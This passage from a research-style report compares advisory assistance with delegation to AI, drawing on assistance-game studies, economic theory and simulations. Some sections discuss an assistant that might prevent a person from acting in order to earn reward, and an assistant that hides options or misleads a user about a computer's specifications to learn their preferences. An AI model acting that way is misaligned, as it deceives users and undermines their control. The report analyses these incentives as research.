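Laidlaw and colleagues built a much larger game in Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. A person and an assistant build a house on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each of which can hold one of ten block types, including air. Only the person sees the finished house, which appears as a transparent blueprint. The assistant chooses among more than 20,000 actions, although most are invalid at any moment. A correct placement or removal earns 1 point and an incorrect one loses 1. There are over 10^400 possible goals, but real houses have walls, floors and roofs, so a few blocks reveal a lot about the rest.

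A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, failed at this task. Early in training, an assistant that doesn't know the goal mostly places wrong blocks, so PPO learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly. But Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this change means the task is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might earn more reward by stopping the person from acting so that it can do the work itself.

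AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from acting on the prediction. It extends AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by searching through possible continuations. This search requires predicting how the other player will respond and estimating what each move is worth, and in an assistance game both depend on the hidden goal. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network to choose an action, estimate how well things will go from here, assign a probability to each block type at each position in the finished house, and predict the person's next action. The search uses the last two outputs to simulate what might happen. The network then learns from the search results, and the cycle repeats.

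Training also requires a simulated person. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in 18 building sessions, half of them with an experienced player as assistant, and compared eight models of human behaviour. Models that assumed roughly optimal behaviour, including a noisily rational one, predicted real actions poorly and built too fast, finishing at least 96% of the house in five minutes, compared with 42% for real people. Models that purely imitated the recordings predicted actions well but built too slowly. The best compromise combined imitation with planning. Assistants trained with the near-optimal models did worst when paired with the other simulated people, which is a reason for caution about all theory that relies on noisy rationality.

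| Simulated person | Assistant | House completed | Human actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Imitation | Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| Imitation | AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| Imitation and planning | None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Imitation and planning | Trained to imitate a human assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
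| Imitation and planning | AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

With the weaker simulated person, AssistanceZero improved the result and reduced the person's work. With the more realistic one, the main benefit was less work. The person took 27% fewer actions, but completion rose by only 2.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of 2.4. The imitating assistant in the table resembles the early stages of chatbot training, but it learned from only about nine sessions of a human assistant, so the comparison may understate how well imitation can work.

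Laidlaw and colleagues then tested the assistants with 16 people. Each person built the same house five times, first alone for practice and then under four conditions: alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert who could not see the blueprint. The order of the four conditions varied between participants to balance the effect of practice, and nobody was told which assistant they had. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the helpfulness of AssistanceZero at an average of 3.1, against 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how it handled corrections. If it had built the walls too high and the person broke one block, it inferred the right height and removed the other excess blocks.

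This assistant works under what this report calls partial delegation, which falls between advice and full delegation. It places blocks without asking for approval, but the person keeps building next to it, and each thing the person does is a new clue about the objective. This suits Minecraft because a wrong block takes one action to remove, while buying the wrong non-refundable ticket can't be undone. The study also gave participants an exact blueprint, so they knew their objective exactly, even though the assistant didn't. The count of human actions leaves out the effort of watching the assistant.

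Laidlaw and colleagues think the same approach could train chatbots. Messages would be the actions, task descriptions would be the goals, one language model would play the user, and another would judge at the end whether the task was done. Scoring the assistant on the whole conversation would encourage it to ask clarifying questions. Lawrence Chan, who worked on assistance games as a student, is more sceptical. In *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper 7 years later*, Chan writes that such models were never widely adopted because they were too hard to apply to large systems. By 2022, researchers had settled on the cruder method of training on human preferences, with no person acting alongside the AI.

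### When a robot reads people too literally

The human model behind AssistanceZero drew partly on recordings of people building with help. Much work on goal inference instead assumes that people act as if they were alone. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows how this assumption can leave a person with no way to get what they want.

In their example, a person and a robot are building either a low shape or a tall one out of four blocks, and only the person knows which. Two blocks are already stacked. The low shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The person places the third block and the robot places the fourth. Each correct block is worth 1 and each incorrect one −1.

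The robot assumes that the person builds flawlessly and ignores the robot. Someone who wants the low shape then has to place a block at the side. Someone who wants the tall shape can start with either block, so the robot gives each a probability of 50%. If b is the robot's initial probability for the low shape, a block at the side raises it to

P(low | side) = b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this limit an inference ceiling. The robot adds its own block at the side only if the result is above one half, which requires b to be above one third. Suppose b is 20% and the person wants the low shape. If the person puts a block at the side, the probability of the low shape rises to only 33%, so the robot puts the last block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person puts a block on top instead, the robot rules out the low shape and places the last block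 at the side, which also completes the tall shape. The person can't prevent this outcome with either move. Assuming a more rational person doesn't help, because the formula already assumes perfect rationality.

The way out is for the robot to treat the person's action as a deliberate signal. It imagines a person who expects to work with a literal-minded robot that sometimes errs, and who picks the action that will get the best result from that robot. With b at 20% and the imagined robot's reliability β set to 1, that robot would follow a side block with another side block 34% of the time, and a top block with another top block 12% of the time. The person's expected rewards are then:

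| Shape the person wants | Block at the side | Block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Tall | 1.32 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants the low shape should therefore place a block at the side, and someone who wants the tall shape should place one on top. The real robot works this out too, so when it sees a block at the side, it is certain that the person wants the low shape and completes that shape. This works for any b strictly between 0 and 1.

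This reasoning works well because each goal has its own best signal and the person loses nothing by sending it, as when someone who wants the tall shape starts with the top block. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning is enough to reach an optimal solution in games with these two properties. They leave cases where one action fits several goals to later work. The proof also assumes that the person is almost perfectly rational. When b is below one third, the difference between the person's options shrinks as the imagined robot becomes more reliable, so the person has to choose more precisely.

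A more practical worry is that the person may not be signalling at all. Suppose b is 20% and people want the low shape in 20% of games. If people who want the tall shape start with either block at random, a robot that treats every action as a signal builds the wrong shape in 40% of all games. The literal-minded robot gets only 20% wrong, but it fails in every game in which the person wants the low shape. Earlier researchers similarly objected that this kind of reasoning is sensitive to wrong assumptions about people. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the reasoning makes the robot more responsive to people's actions whether or not the assumptions hold. A person who knows how the robot interprets their actions can then get either shape, which is impossible with the literal-minded robot.

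They checked their results by calculation, not with human participants. Their game also doesn't allow questions, though asking "low or tall?" would immediately settle which one the person wants. The problem would hardly arise if the AI only gave advice, because the person would place the last block.

### When people are still learning what they want

All these models assume that the person knows θ. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops this assumption. A multi-armed bandit is a standard model of learning by trial and error, named after slot machines. Each arm has an unknown average reward, and the player must balance trying new arms against using the best one so far. In the assistive version, the person asks for an arm, the robot pulls that arm or a different one, and the person experiences the reward. The robot sees the requests but not the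 rewards. The measure of failure is regret, the total reward lost by not always pulling the best arm.

If the person already knows the best arm and only occasionally requests the wrong one, the robot can pull whichever arm the person has requested most often, and its total regret stays finite however long the game lasts. The same strategy can fail badly with a person who is still learning. Suppose a traveller knows what a museum visit is worth, tries one garden on a rainy day and asks for museums from then on. A robot that follows the most frequent request will book museums forever, and the traveller will never learn that they prefer gardens. Chan and colleagues prove that this kind of lock-in can happen with positive probability.

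A robot can avoid the trap if it accounts for the fact that the person is still learning. This works as long as the person asks most often for the arm with the best average reward so far. The robot has the person try every arm repeatedly, but less and less often, and otherwise follows the most frequent request. The pair eventually settles on the best arm, even if the person alone would have explored too little.

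People who learn well alone are not always the easiest to help. A person who follows the rule "win-stay, lose-shift" asks for the same arm after a success and a different one after a failure. This strategy works poorly alone, because the person keeps abandoning the best arm after a single bad result. But when rewards are only success or failure, the robot can infer the last result from each request and use these results to work out which arm is best. In simulations with four arms and 50 rounds, such a person had an average regret of 3.5 with help, close to the 3.2 of the best strategy without help. Across a dozen simulated strategies, those that revealed more about the best arm tended to have lower regret with help (correlation −0.82).

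The simulations also show how much harm a wrong model of the human can do. One simulated person chose the arm that had performed best so far 90% of the time and a random arm otherwise. A robot with the right model of this person increased the total reward by 2.13, while one that assumed the person already knew the best arm reduced it by 3.95. Help based on that assumption was worse than no help for four of the five learning strategies. But a robot trained for the 90% strategy helped all four imperfect learners, so a roughly right model of learning may sometimes be enough.

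In another version of the game, the robot decides in each round whether to act alone or let the person choose. The trained robot first pulled the arms evenly to give the person experience of each one, then let the person choose while it watched, and finally pulled the arm it judged best until the end. The first phase disappeared when the robot was trained with a person who already knew the best arm. So for someone whose tastes are still forming, the best arrangement can change during a task, and giving the AI full control makes most sense after the person has spent some time choosing from experience.

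These experiments use simple programs in place of people, and Chan lists the lack of real human data as a weakness in a later review, *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*. Chan considers the lock-in result the paper's main contribution and worries that the setting is too simple to be interesting. It is also unclear how to build a model of human learning into a practical system.

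### When a helpful assistant hides information

An assistant can also influence what the person sees, which gives even a perfectly well-meaning assistant a reason to withhold information. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies assistants that fully share the person's goal. It calls an action interfering if it leaves the person with less information than another available action with otherwise the same effects.

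An assistant may interfere to pass on something it knows. In one example, a programmer asks for a list of the available versions of a software package, and only the assistant knows which are compatible with the rest of the system. If it can't send a message, the best it can do is remove the incompatible versions from the list. A programmer who knows the assistant does this gains information, because every version still on the list is compatible, while one who doesn't know loses information. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal solution without interference in a broader sense that accounts for what the person can infer from the assistant's policy.

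In a more troubling case, the assistant misleads the user to find out what they want. A user chooses between two computers for a job. Both use ordinary processors, but the assistant makes one look as if it has graphics processors. The user's choice reveals which kind they prefer, and the assistant uses this later when choosing for them. The user could have signalled the preference through an agreed code, but people are unlikely to do this. The assistant has no incentive to mislead the user in this way if the two can communicate freely. Emmons and colleagues point out that in practice communication takes time and effort, and that the two sides may misunderstand each other.

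The remaining reason is human error. Suppose a user chooses between two options for a command. The worse option is worth 0 and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A long manual shows which is better and by how much, while a short summary shows only which is better. With the summary, a noisily rational user with β = 1 always chooses between an expected value of 4 and 0, which yields 3.93 on average. With the manual, the user faces an easy choice between 7 and 0 half the time and a harder one between 1 and 0 the other half, which yields 3.86 on average, so the user does slightly better with less information. This result assumes that the formula for noisy rationality describes real users, though, and a real user who knows for certain which option is better has little reason to pick the other one.

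These incentives apply to advice as much as to delegation. An adviser that shortens a list of museums does what the assistant did with the software versions, and the traveller can't object to omissions they don't know about. In a simulated game in which a person picks a product, hiding some products conveyed what the assistant knew about them but destroyed information that only the person had. The assistant's incentive to hide products grew stronger the more it knew.

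### Learning to work together over many rounds

Most people will use an assistant for more than one task, and the person and assistant can develop shared habits. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how quickly a person and an assistant can learn to work well together. In each of T rounds, the person has a preference, which may change between rounds, and takes an action. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, and responds. Both then see the reward. This makes learning easier for the assistant than in the bandit game, where it never sees a reward.

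Their measure is assistance regret:

α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight) − (total reward earned)

A pair of policies is a rule for how the person acts on each preference and a rule for how the assistant responds to each action. With α = 1, the person and the assistant have to match the best pair. This is difficult because there are so many pairs. With 10 possible preferences, 5 human actions and 5 responses, there are 5^15, or about 30 billion.

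Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient algorithms that let the person and the assistant learn to earn, on average, at least a share α = 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible reward. They prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher share in general, unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false. The 63% is a worst-case guarantee, and the pair may do much better in ordinary cases.

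Regret against this target over T rounds grows roughly in proportion to T^(3/4). The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks as T^(−1/4), and halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the two sides agree in advance on how to translate sequences of human actions into policies for the assistant, regret grows only as the square root of T, and halving the average shortfall takes about four times as many rounds.

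The guarantee covers a pair of algorithms, one for the person and one for the assistant. The person's algorithm calculates a good joint plan and changes it rarely, so that the assistant has time to adapt. Real people won't do this calculation, although they may well need to keep their habits stable too. Preferences can change from round to round, but the whole sequence has to be fixed before the first round. This condition fails for a traveller whose tastes are shaped by the trips the assistant has already planned. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that there are fundamental limits on what the two sides can learn if later preferences can depend on earlier rounds.

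## Theory: who should decide when each side knows something the other does not

In an assistance game, the AI wants whatever the person wants and only has to find out what that is. Economists have long studied a different problem, in which an expert knows facts that the decision-maker lacks but wants a slightly different result. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) compares delegating the decision to such an expert with taking the expert's advice and then deciding. Delegating is better unless the conflict of interest is too large relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty.

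### A biased expert

Suppose a traveller has to set a budget for a trip. The best amount depends on local prices and is between 0 and 1, measured in thousands of dollars. The traveller considers every value in that range equally likely. An AI system run by a travel company knows the best amount, but the company earns a commission, so the AI aims for 0.2 more. The traveller knows about this 0.2 difference. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the actual budget and that side's target.

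If the traveller delegates, the AI overspends by 0.2 and the traveller loses 0.2², or 0.04. A traveller who ignores the AI does best by spending 0.5 and loses 1/12, or about 0.083, on average.

The traveller can't correct the AI's advice by subtracting 0.2, because an AI that expects this will add 0.4. Crawford and Sobel showed in 1982 that only vague messages remain credible when the adviser can say anything without penalty and nobody can check it. Here the AI can credibly send two messages: "low" if the best amount is under $100, and "high" otherwise. The traveller then spends the midpoint of the reported range, $50 or $550. When the best amount is exactly $100, the AI wants $300, which is equally far from both. It prefers $50 below that cutoff and $550 above it, so it has no reason to lie. The traveller's average loss is (0.1³ + 0.9³)/12, or about 0.061, which is worse than delegating.

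For any bias b, the loss from advice in this example is

1/(12N²) + b² × (N² − 1)/3

where N is the number of messages the AI can credibly send, the largest whole number for which 2N(N − 1)b is below 1.

| AI's bias | Credible messages | Loss with strategic advice | Loss with delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.04 |
| 0.27 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.073 |
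| 0.3 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.09 |

With two or more messages, the second term alone is at least b², so delegation is better than advice whenever the advice contains any information. Delegation stops being the best choice at a bias of about 0.289, and by that point the traveller does best to ignore the AI.

Dessein also finds that keeping a veto usually makes the decision-maker worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. In the off-switch game, a rational person's veto never does harm. The results probably differ because the machine in that game has no interests of its own, whereas a biased expert who expects vetoes can adjust proposals to get around them.

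The ranking of advice and delegation also depends on what the expert knows. In *Informational control and organizational design*, the ranking reverses when the conflict of interest is small, because the decision-maker can limit how precise the expert's information is. In *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, the expert chooses what to find out. An expert with full control learns only which decision is best for the expert, while an adviser may have reason to gather information that is equally useful to both sides.

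### Honest reports and unknown biases

All the losses from advice in the table come from strategic exaggeration. If the AI reports the best amount truthfully, the traveller spends that amount and loses nothing, even if the AI prefers a different amount. In that case, advice beats delegation whenever the bias is above zero.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik 2008) covers an intermediate case, in which an expert can lie but loses more from bigger lies. The expert still almost always exaggerates, and the decision-maker allows for it, so a truthful report would be taken to mean something lower than the truth. As the loss from lying grows, the reports approach the truth. In Kartik's version of the example above, advice can beat delegation at any level of conflict once that loss is not too small.

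Bertomeu (2026), in *Private Languages*, instead bases the penalty on a report's distance from a private reference point, such as an analyst's own valuation model. Even a small penalty can then bring advice close to full disclosure, while with no penalty the expert returns to vague messages. The near-full disclosure comes with heavily inflated reports, for which the expert bears the penalty. Both papers are about people and firms, but a developer who penalises an AI for reports that depart from its own internal estimates would be doing something similar.

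An AI that truthfully recommends the budget it prefers still passes its bias on to anyone who follows the recommendation. It avoids this if it truthfully reports local prices instead.

Dessein's comparison assumes that the decision-maker knows the size of the bias. If the traveller knows only that the bias is 0 or 0.4 with equal probability, the average is still 0.2, but delegation loses 0.08 on average, twice as much as before and nearly as much as having no AI. The loss from strategic advice also changes, because the traveller no longer knows how much to discount the message, so the threshold of 0.289 no longer applies.

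Sometimes the two sides want the same thing and differ only in their initial beliefs. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) finds that in this case advice and delegation do equally well, provided the decision-maker can choose an expert with suitable beliefs. This is because the decision-maker always finds it best to follow that expert's recommendation.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Honest advice can still do harm if the person combines it badly with what they already know. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model a person and an AI estimating the same unknown quantity from partly overlapping information.

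Suppose the traveller wants to estimate the queue at a museum. The traveller has four equally informative clues and the AI has nine, three of which the traveller also has. What everyone knows about museum queues in general is worth one more clue. The average squared error of a well-made estimate is one divided by the number of distinct clues behind it:

| Who makes the estimate | Average squared error |
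|---|---|
| Traveller alone | 1/5 = 0.200 |
| AI alone | 1/10 = 0.100 |
| Traveller who combines everything correctly | 1/11 = 0.091 |
| Traveller who treats the AI's estimate as independent | 0.102 |

A traveller who combines the estimates correctly always does at least as well as they would without the AI, since they could ignore it, and at least as well as the AI alone. But combining them correctly requires knowing which clues the traveller and the AI have in common. The last traveller in the table gives the three shared clues double weight, a mistake called correlation neglect. This traveller gains a lot from the advice but would have done slightly better by leaving the estimate to the AI. Amin and colleagues cite evidence that radiologists combine AI predictions with their own information imperfectly, and that this can make their diagnoses worse.

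In general, let τ_H and τ_A be the precision of the person's and the AI's information, τ_0 the precision of what is known beforehand, and λ (lambda) the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. In the example these are 4, 9, 1 and 1/3. The error of a person with correlation neglect is

1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ_0 + τ_H + τ_A

The AI alone beats this person when τ_A exceeds the automation threshold:

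τ_auto = [τ_H − 2λτ_0 + √((τ_H − 2λτ_0)² + 8λτ_H(τ_0 + τ_H))] / (4λ)

In the example, the threshold is about 8.5 clues, just below the AI's nine. More overlap lowers the threshold. It drops to 6.2 if the traveller already knows half of the AI's clues, and rises to 10.7 if the traveller knows only a quarter. Expertise raises the threshold, to about 17 for a traveller with eight clues instead of four. Amin and colleagues expect training, or an interface that separates new information from old, to raise it as well. Someone who combines the information perfectly has no such threshold.

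Advice from a weak AI can be worse than none. If the AI has only two clues and the traveller already has both, correlation neglect raises the traveller's error from 0.200 to 0.224. Advice can do harm when the person already has more than half of the AI's clues, but it stops doing so once τ_A exceeds (τ_0 + τ_H)(2λ − 1). When the overlap is very high, above 90% in the example, having the AI advise the traveller is never the best arrangement. As the AI becomes more capable, the best arrangement switches directly from the traveller deciding alone to the AI deciding alone.

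Amin and colleagues conclude that automation eventually performs better if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. But their formula implies that the AI alone can perform better only if it has more than half of the person's information, no matter how much other information it collects.

Accuracy alone is also a poor guide to how useful an AI's advice is. In one of Amin and colleagues' examples, a disease affects 0.1% of patients. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients, using separate evidence. A positive result from either one alone means only a 6.5% chance of disease, which may be too low to justify treatment. If both are positive, the chance rises to 83.1%, which can be enough to settle the decision.

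### No safe rule for combining forecasts

In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove that, for yes-or-no predictions, a fixed rule mostly can't combine two sides' judgments safely unless someone knows how those judgments overlap. They assume that both sides are calibrated, meaning that events they give a 75% chance happen 75% of the time. A rule takes the two probabilities and returns yes or no. It is reliable if it is never less accurate than the less accurate of the two sides, which is a weak requirement. They show that every reliable rule always follows the same side, except possibly when the other side is completely certain.

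A small example built with their method shows how a sensible rule fails. A traveller and an AI forecast on 18 days whether a boat will run:

| Days | Traveller's forecast | AI's forecast | Did the boat run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/3 | 3/4 | No |
| 1 | 1/3 | Certain | Yes |
| 6 | Certain | 3/4 | Yes |
| 2 | 3/4 | 1/3 | No |
| 1 | Certain | 1/3 | Yes |
| 6 | 3/4 | Certain | Yes |

Both sides are calibrated. For instance, when the traveller gives a chance of 3/4, the boat runs on six days out of eight. Each side alone is wrong on three days. If they follow whoever is more confident, they predict that the boat will run on the four days when one gives 1/3 and the other 3/4, and it never does. This rule is wrong on four days, more than either side alone. Averaging the two probabilities gives the same four errors.

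If they follow the traveller except when the AI is certain, they are wrong on only two days here. High confidence isn't enough, because a 95% forecast may be badly off in exactly the cases where the other side disagrees.

With a record of past forecasts and outcomes, they could do better still. The record would show that the boat never runs when the forecasts are 1/3 and 3/4, and a rule based on it would be right on all 18 days. Peng and colleagues see two ways around the theorem. One is to have such data on how the two sides' errors are correlated. The other is for the two sides to judge independently, which nobody can guarantee for a person and an AI. The ideal traveller in the queue example always gained because they had the kind of knowledge such a record provides.

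The theorem applies only to fixed rules for yes-or-no questions, with performance measured by the share of correct answers. If the goal is a small squared error, averaging the two sides' probabilities never gives a larger error than that of the worse side. The theorem is also a worst-case result, so it shows that every such rule fails in some case, but not that it fails often.

### How the choice changes human effort

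So far the person's information has been fixed. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) let it depend on how hard the person works. A company gives either an employee or an AI the final say over which project to pursue. The AI finds the company's favourite project with probability E. The employee finds their own favourite with probability e, and a higher e takes more effort. Whoever has the final say chooses the project they found, or accepts the other's if they found none. If neither finds a project, the company pursues none. Both sides report truthfully, so Dessein's problem with advice doesn't arise.

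The employee has less reason to work when the AI decides, because their findings count only if the AI fails. Athey and colleagues describe this as falling "asleep at the wheel". A better AI reduces the employee's effort whoever decides, because the employee has a better backup.

To put numbers on this, let the AI's choice be worth 100 to the company and the employee's 90. The employee values their own choice at 0.8 and the AI's at half that, and effort costs them e²/2. They then choose e = 0.8 × (1 − E/2) if they have the final say and e = 0.8 × (1 − E) if the AI does:

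| AI's success rate | Employee's success rate if employee decides | Employee's success rate if AI decides | Value to company if employee decides | Value to company if AI decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no AI) | 80% | 80% | 72 | 72 |
| 30% | 68% | 56% | 70.8 | 65.3 |
| 50% | 60% | 40% | 74 | 68 |
| 80% | 48% | 16% | 84.8 | 82.9 |
| 95% | 42% | 4% | 92.9 | 95.2 |

The company should leave the decision to the employee until the AI is very reliable, even though the AI's choices are better for the company. An AI that succeeds 30% of the time is worse than no AI, because the employee's effort drops by more than the AI contributes. The person's reliability here depends on how good the AI is and on who decides, whereas the break-even error rate in the off-switch game was calculated with that reliability held fixed.

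These figures depend on how strongly effort responds and on how far the employee's interests differ from the company's. If the employee's choices are worth little to the company, the AI should decide even when it is unreliable. Athey and colleagues also show that a company might choose a less reliable AI, or an "antagonistic" one whose choices the employees dislike, to keep its employees working.

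### When the private information is the objective

In most of these models, the hidden information is a fact about the case, such as local prices or whether a patient is ill. When the person's objective is hidden from the AI, each side knows something the other needs. For example, the AI may know the prices, while only the traveller knows how much they mind paying.

Dessein's case for delegation is then much weaker, since it relies on an adviser that distorts the facts to get its own way. An AI trying to serve the traveller has no such motive. Its apparent bias is an error about the traveller's taste, and neither side knows the size of that error in advance. Suppose the best budget is the sum of a price component and a taste component. The loss from full delegation is the AI's average squared error about taste, while the loss from honest advice is the traveller's remaining squared error about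 prices. The traveller should delegate if the first loss is smaller. An AI that is typically off by 0.2 loses 0.04, the same as the biased expert, but it can reduce this loss by asking a good question, which would not remove the expert's conflict of interest.

A tacit objective favours advice over delegation, because the AI can explain prices to the traveller much more easily than the traveller can explain their taste to the AI. This advantage disappears if the facts are too complicated for the traveller to use.

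Double-counting is still a risk. An AI that has learned a traveller's tastes from their past choices may recommend yet another art museum, and the traveller may take this as independent confirmation that they love art. But the automation threshold should be harder to reach. Amin and colleagues allow for clues that an AI can't access, and these probably include much of what people know about their own wishes. An AI that has watched someone for years may still pass the halfway mark.

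The exception in the No Free Lunch theorem also applies here. It suggests a form of partial delegation in which the AI decides and the person overrules it only when certain that they don't want the result. This is safe only if the person's certainty is justified, which is doubtful for someone who has not yet formed an objective. The other solution, learning from past outcomes, requires the person to judge the results, since nobody else can tell whether the trip was good.

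The model by Athey and colleagues changes most when the company and the employee are the same person. If the AI knows the objective perfectly, it doesn't matter who has the final say. If the AI sometimes misjudges the objective, its choices are worth less to the person than their own, and keeping the final say is never worse than giving it to the AI. The person can put in the same effort as they would if the AI decided, and use the AI's choice only when they have found nothing better. Under both arrangements, the person puts in less effort as the AI gets better at finding options.

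## Simulated users: advice against automation

Theory gives conditions under which advice or delegation is better, but not how much better it is in a realistic task. De Peuter and Kaski measured the difference in simulations of two tasks, planning a day trip and managing a shop's stock. They gave simulated users different kinds of help and compared how much the results were worth to those users. The assistant knew how each task worked but had to infer what the user wanted and which biases affected their choices.

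### A person who thinks first and then considers the advice

At each step, the simulated person picks an action without help and only then looks at the suggestion. The initial pick is noisily rational, with reliability β₁. It depends on Q(a), the value the person expects from action a, including the later actions it makes possible. The person then switches from a to the suggested action a′ with probability

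P(switch) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β₂ × [Q(a′) − Q(a)]))

This probability is one half if the two actions are equally good, and it approaches one as the gain from switching grows. In the day trip, De Peuter and Kaski set β₂ to ten times β₁, since judging one suggestion is easier than finding a good option among many.

To illustrate this factor of ten, suppose β₁ is 2 and trips are worth between 0 and 1. Suppose also that 99 of the 100 places are equally good and the remaining one would add 0.1 more to the trip. The traveller picks this best place unaided about 1% of the time, but accepts it 88% of the time when the assistant suggests it. If a suggestion is 0.1 worse than the traveller's own pick, they accept it only 12% of the time. These simulated people are close to ideal for an adviser because they judge suggestions well but rarely find the best option themselves.

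They also make systematic mistakes. About half of the simulated travellers had an anchoring bias, which makes people resist large changes to a design. These travellers never considered adding a place more than 500 metres from their current route.

### Learning from a rejection

If a person may be biased, their rejection of a suggestion could reflect either their preferences or their bias. Suppose the assistant suggests a garden far from the route. It initially assumes a 50% chance that the traveller likes gardens and, independently, a 50% chance that they have the anchoring bias. An unbiased traveller accepts the suggestion 90% of the time if they like gardens and 10% of the time if they don't, while a biased traveller always rejects it.

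If the traveller refuses, Bayes' rule lowers the probability that they like gardens from 50% to 37% and raises the probability of bias to 67%. An assistant that assumed nobody was biased would put the chance that the traveller likes gardens at only 10%, and might stop suggesting gardens. An assistant that allows for bias can next suggest a garden near the route, which helps to distinguish a dislike of gardens from bias.

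The assistant chooses its advice by repeatedly drawing a possible person from its current beliefs and simulating how that person would react. It runs hundreds of thousands of these simulations and picks the suggestion with the best average result. The simulations include what the assistant would learn from each reaction, so the assistant can favour a suggestion that different kinds of people would react to differently.

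In the day trip, the assistant identified with 95% accuracy whether the traveller had the anchoring bias after two interactions. Versions that assumed everyone or no one had the bias did significantly worse after 11 interactions. Before that, the bias made little difference because good places remained close to the route.

### The day trip

De Peuter and Kaski compared five kinds of help, as well as a person working alone:

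| Method | How it works | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The assistant suggests one change at a time, and the person makes every change | Advisory assistance |
| Hybrid | The assistant can suggest a change or make it directly | Partial delegation |
| Watch, then automate | The assistant watches the person make a fixed number of decisions alone, then takes over | Full delegation after the handover |
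| Ask, then automate | The person compares pairs of complete trips, then the assistant plans alone | Full delegation after the questions |
| Partial automation | The assistant acts by default but can hand single decisions to the person | Partial delegation |

They ran the day trip 75 times, each time with a new traveller and a new set of places, and allowed up to 30 interactions (actions or answers by the traveller).

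From 18 interactions onward, advice produced significantly better trips than working alone or any of the three automated methods. Advice starts slowly because the trip is empty at first and each interaction changes at most one place, whereas an automated planner can fill the whole day after a few answers. The hybrid doesn't have this disadvantage, and it beat working alone and the automated methods from 8 interactions onward. It could also add distant places that a traveller with the anchoring bias would have refused to consider.

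In a further 50 runs, no traveller had the anchoring bias, and the assistant knew this. Advice then overtook automation after only 9 interactions, and the hybrid had no significant advantage over advice. So the anchoring bias, which made travellers refuse good suggestions, accounts for much of the delay in the main experiment.

Counting interactions somewhat favours advice, because an interaction in which the user thinks of an action, reads the suggestion and compares the two counts the same as an unaided decision.

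### The shop

In the second task, a person runs a shop, such as a bakery, that makes three products. Each day, before knowing the demand, they decide how much of each to make, up to 12 units in total. Unsold goods cost money to store, and a customer who finds the shelf empty may not come back. The assistant knows how demand varies but not the profit on each product, the storage cost or the cost of a lost sale. The person knows all of these but plans with a single estimate of demand, which may be too high or too low.

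De Peuter and Kaski ran this task 20 times over 50 days. They left out the method that asks questions first, because the shop has to operate from the first day. The last column of the table shows how far each method closed the gap between the person alone and an automated planner that knows the true objective.

| Method | Total reward (± standard error) | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Automation with the true objective | 187.6 ± 7.6 | 100% |
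| Advice | 185.5 ± 8.5 | 97% |
| Hybrid | 175.0 ± 8.3 | 80% |
| Watch for 10 days, then automate | 165.6 ± 9.0 | 66% |
| Partial automation | 163.1 ± 8.7 | 62% |
| Person alone | 123.7 ± 11.7 | 0% |

Advice did almost as well as a planner that knew exactly what the person wanted, because it combined the person's knowledge of the objective with the assistant's better planning.

The result changes when the methods are compared by how many decisions the person makes. With advice, every day requires a human decision, so after 10 decisions the shop has been open for only 10 days. When the person made very few decisions, automating immediately worked best, even though it used only the assistant's initial assumptions about what people want. From 19 decisions onward the hybrid did best, except when the person made all 50 decisions, where advice did better.

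Partial automation never consulted the person, so in practice it was full delegation. It scored 22.4 points lower than advice but saved the person 50 decisions. Someone willing to give up more than about 0.45 points to avoid one decision would therefore do better to hand over the shop without telling the assistant anything.

Automation did this well without input partly because the objective was not very well hidden. De Peuter and Kaski chose the range of possible values so that storage usually cost less than a lost sale, and profits easily covered both. A production plan that suited one owner therefore often suited another. The day trip is different, since a plan for someone who loves art may be useless to someone who loves gardens.

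The hybrid scored 10.5 points lower than advice alone, even though it could give the same advice and also act directly. With correct beliefs and perfect planning, an extra option can't lower the expected result, so the loss must come from direct actions that the assistant wrongly judged to be worthwhile.

### Does rejection explain the advantage?

De Peuter and Kaski attribute much of the advantage of advice to the person's ability to reject bad suggestions before they take effect.

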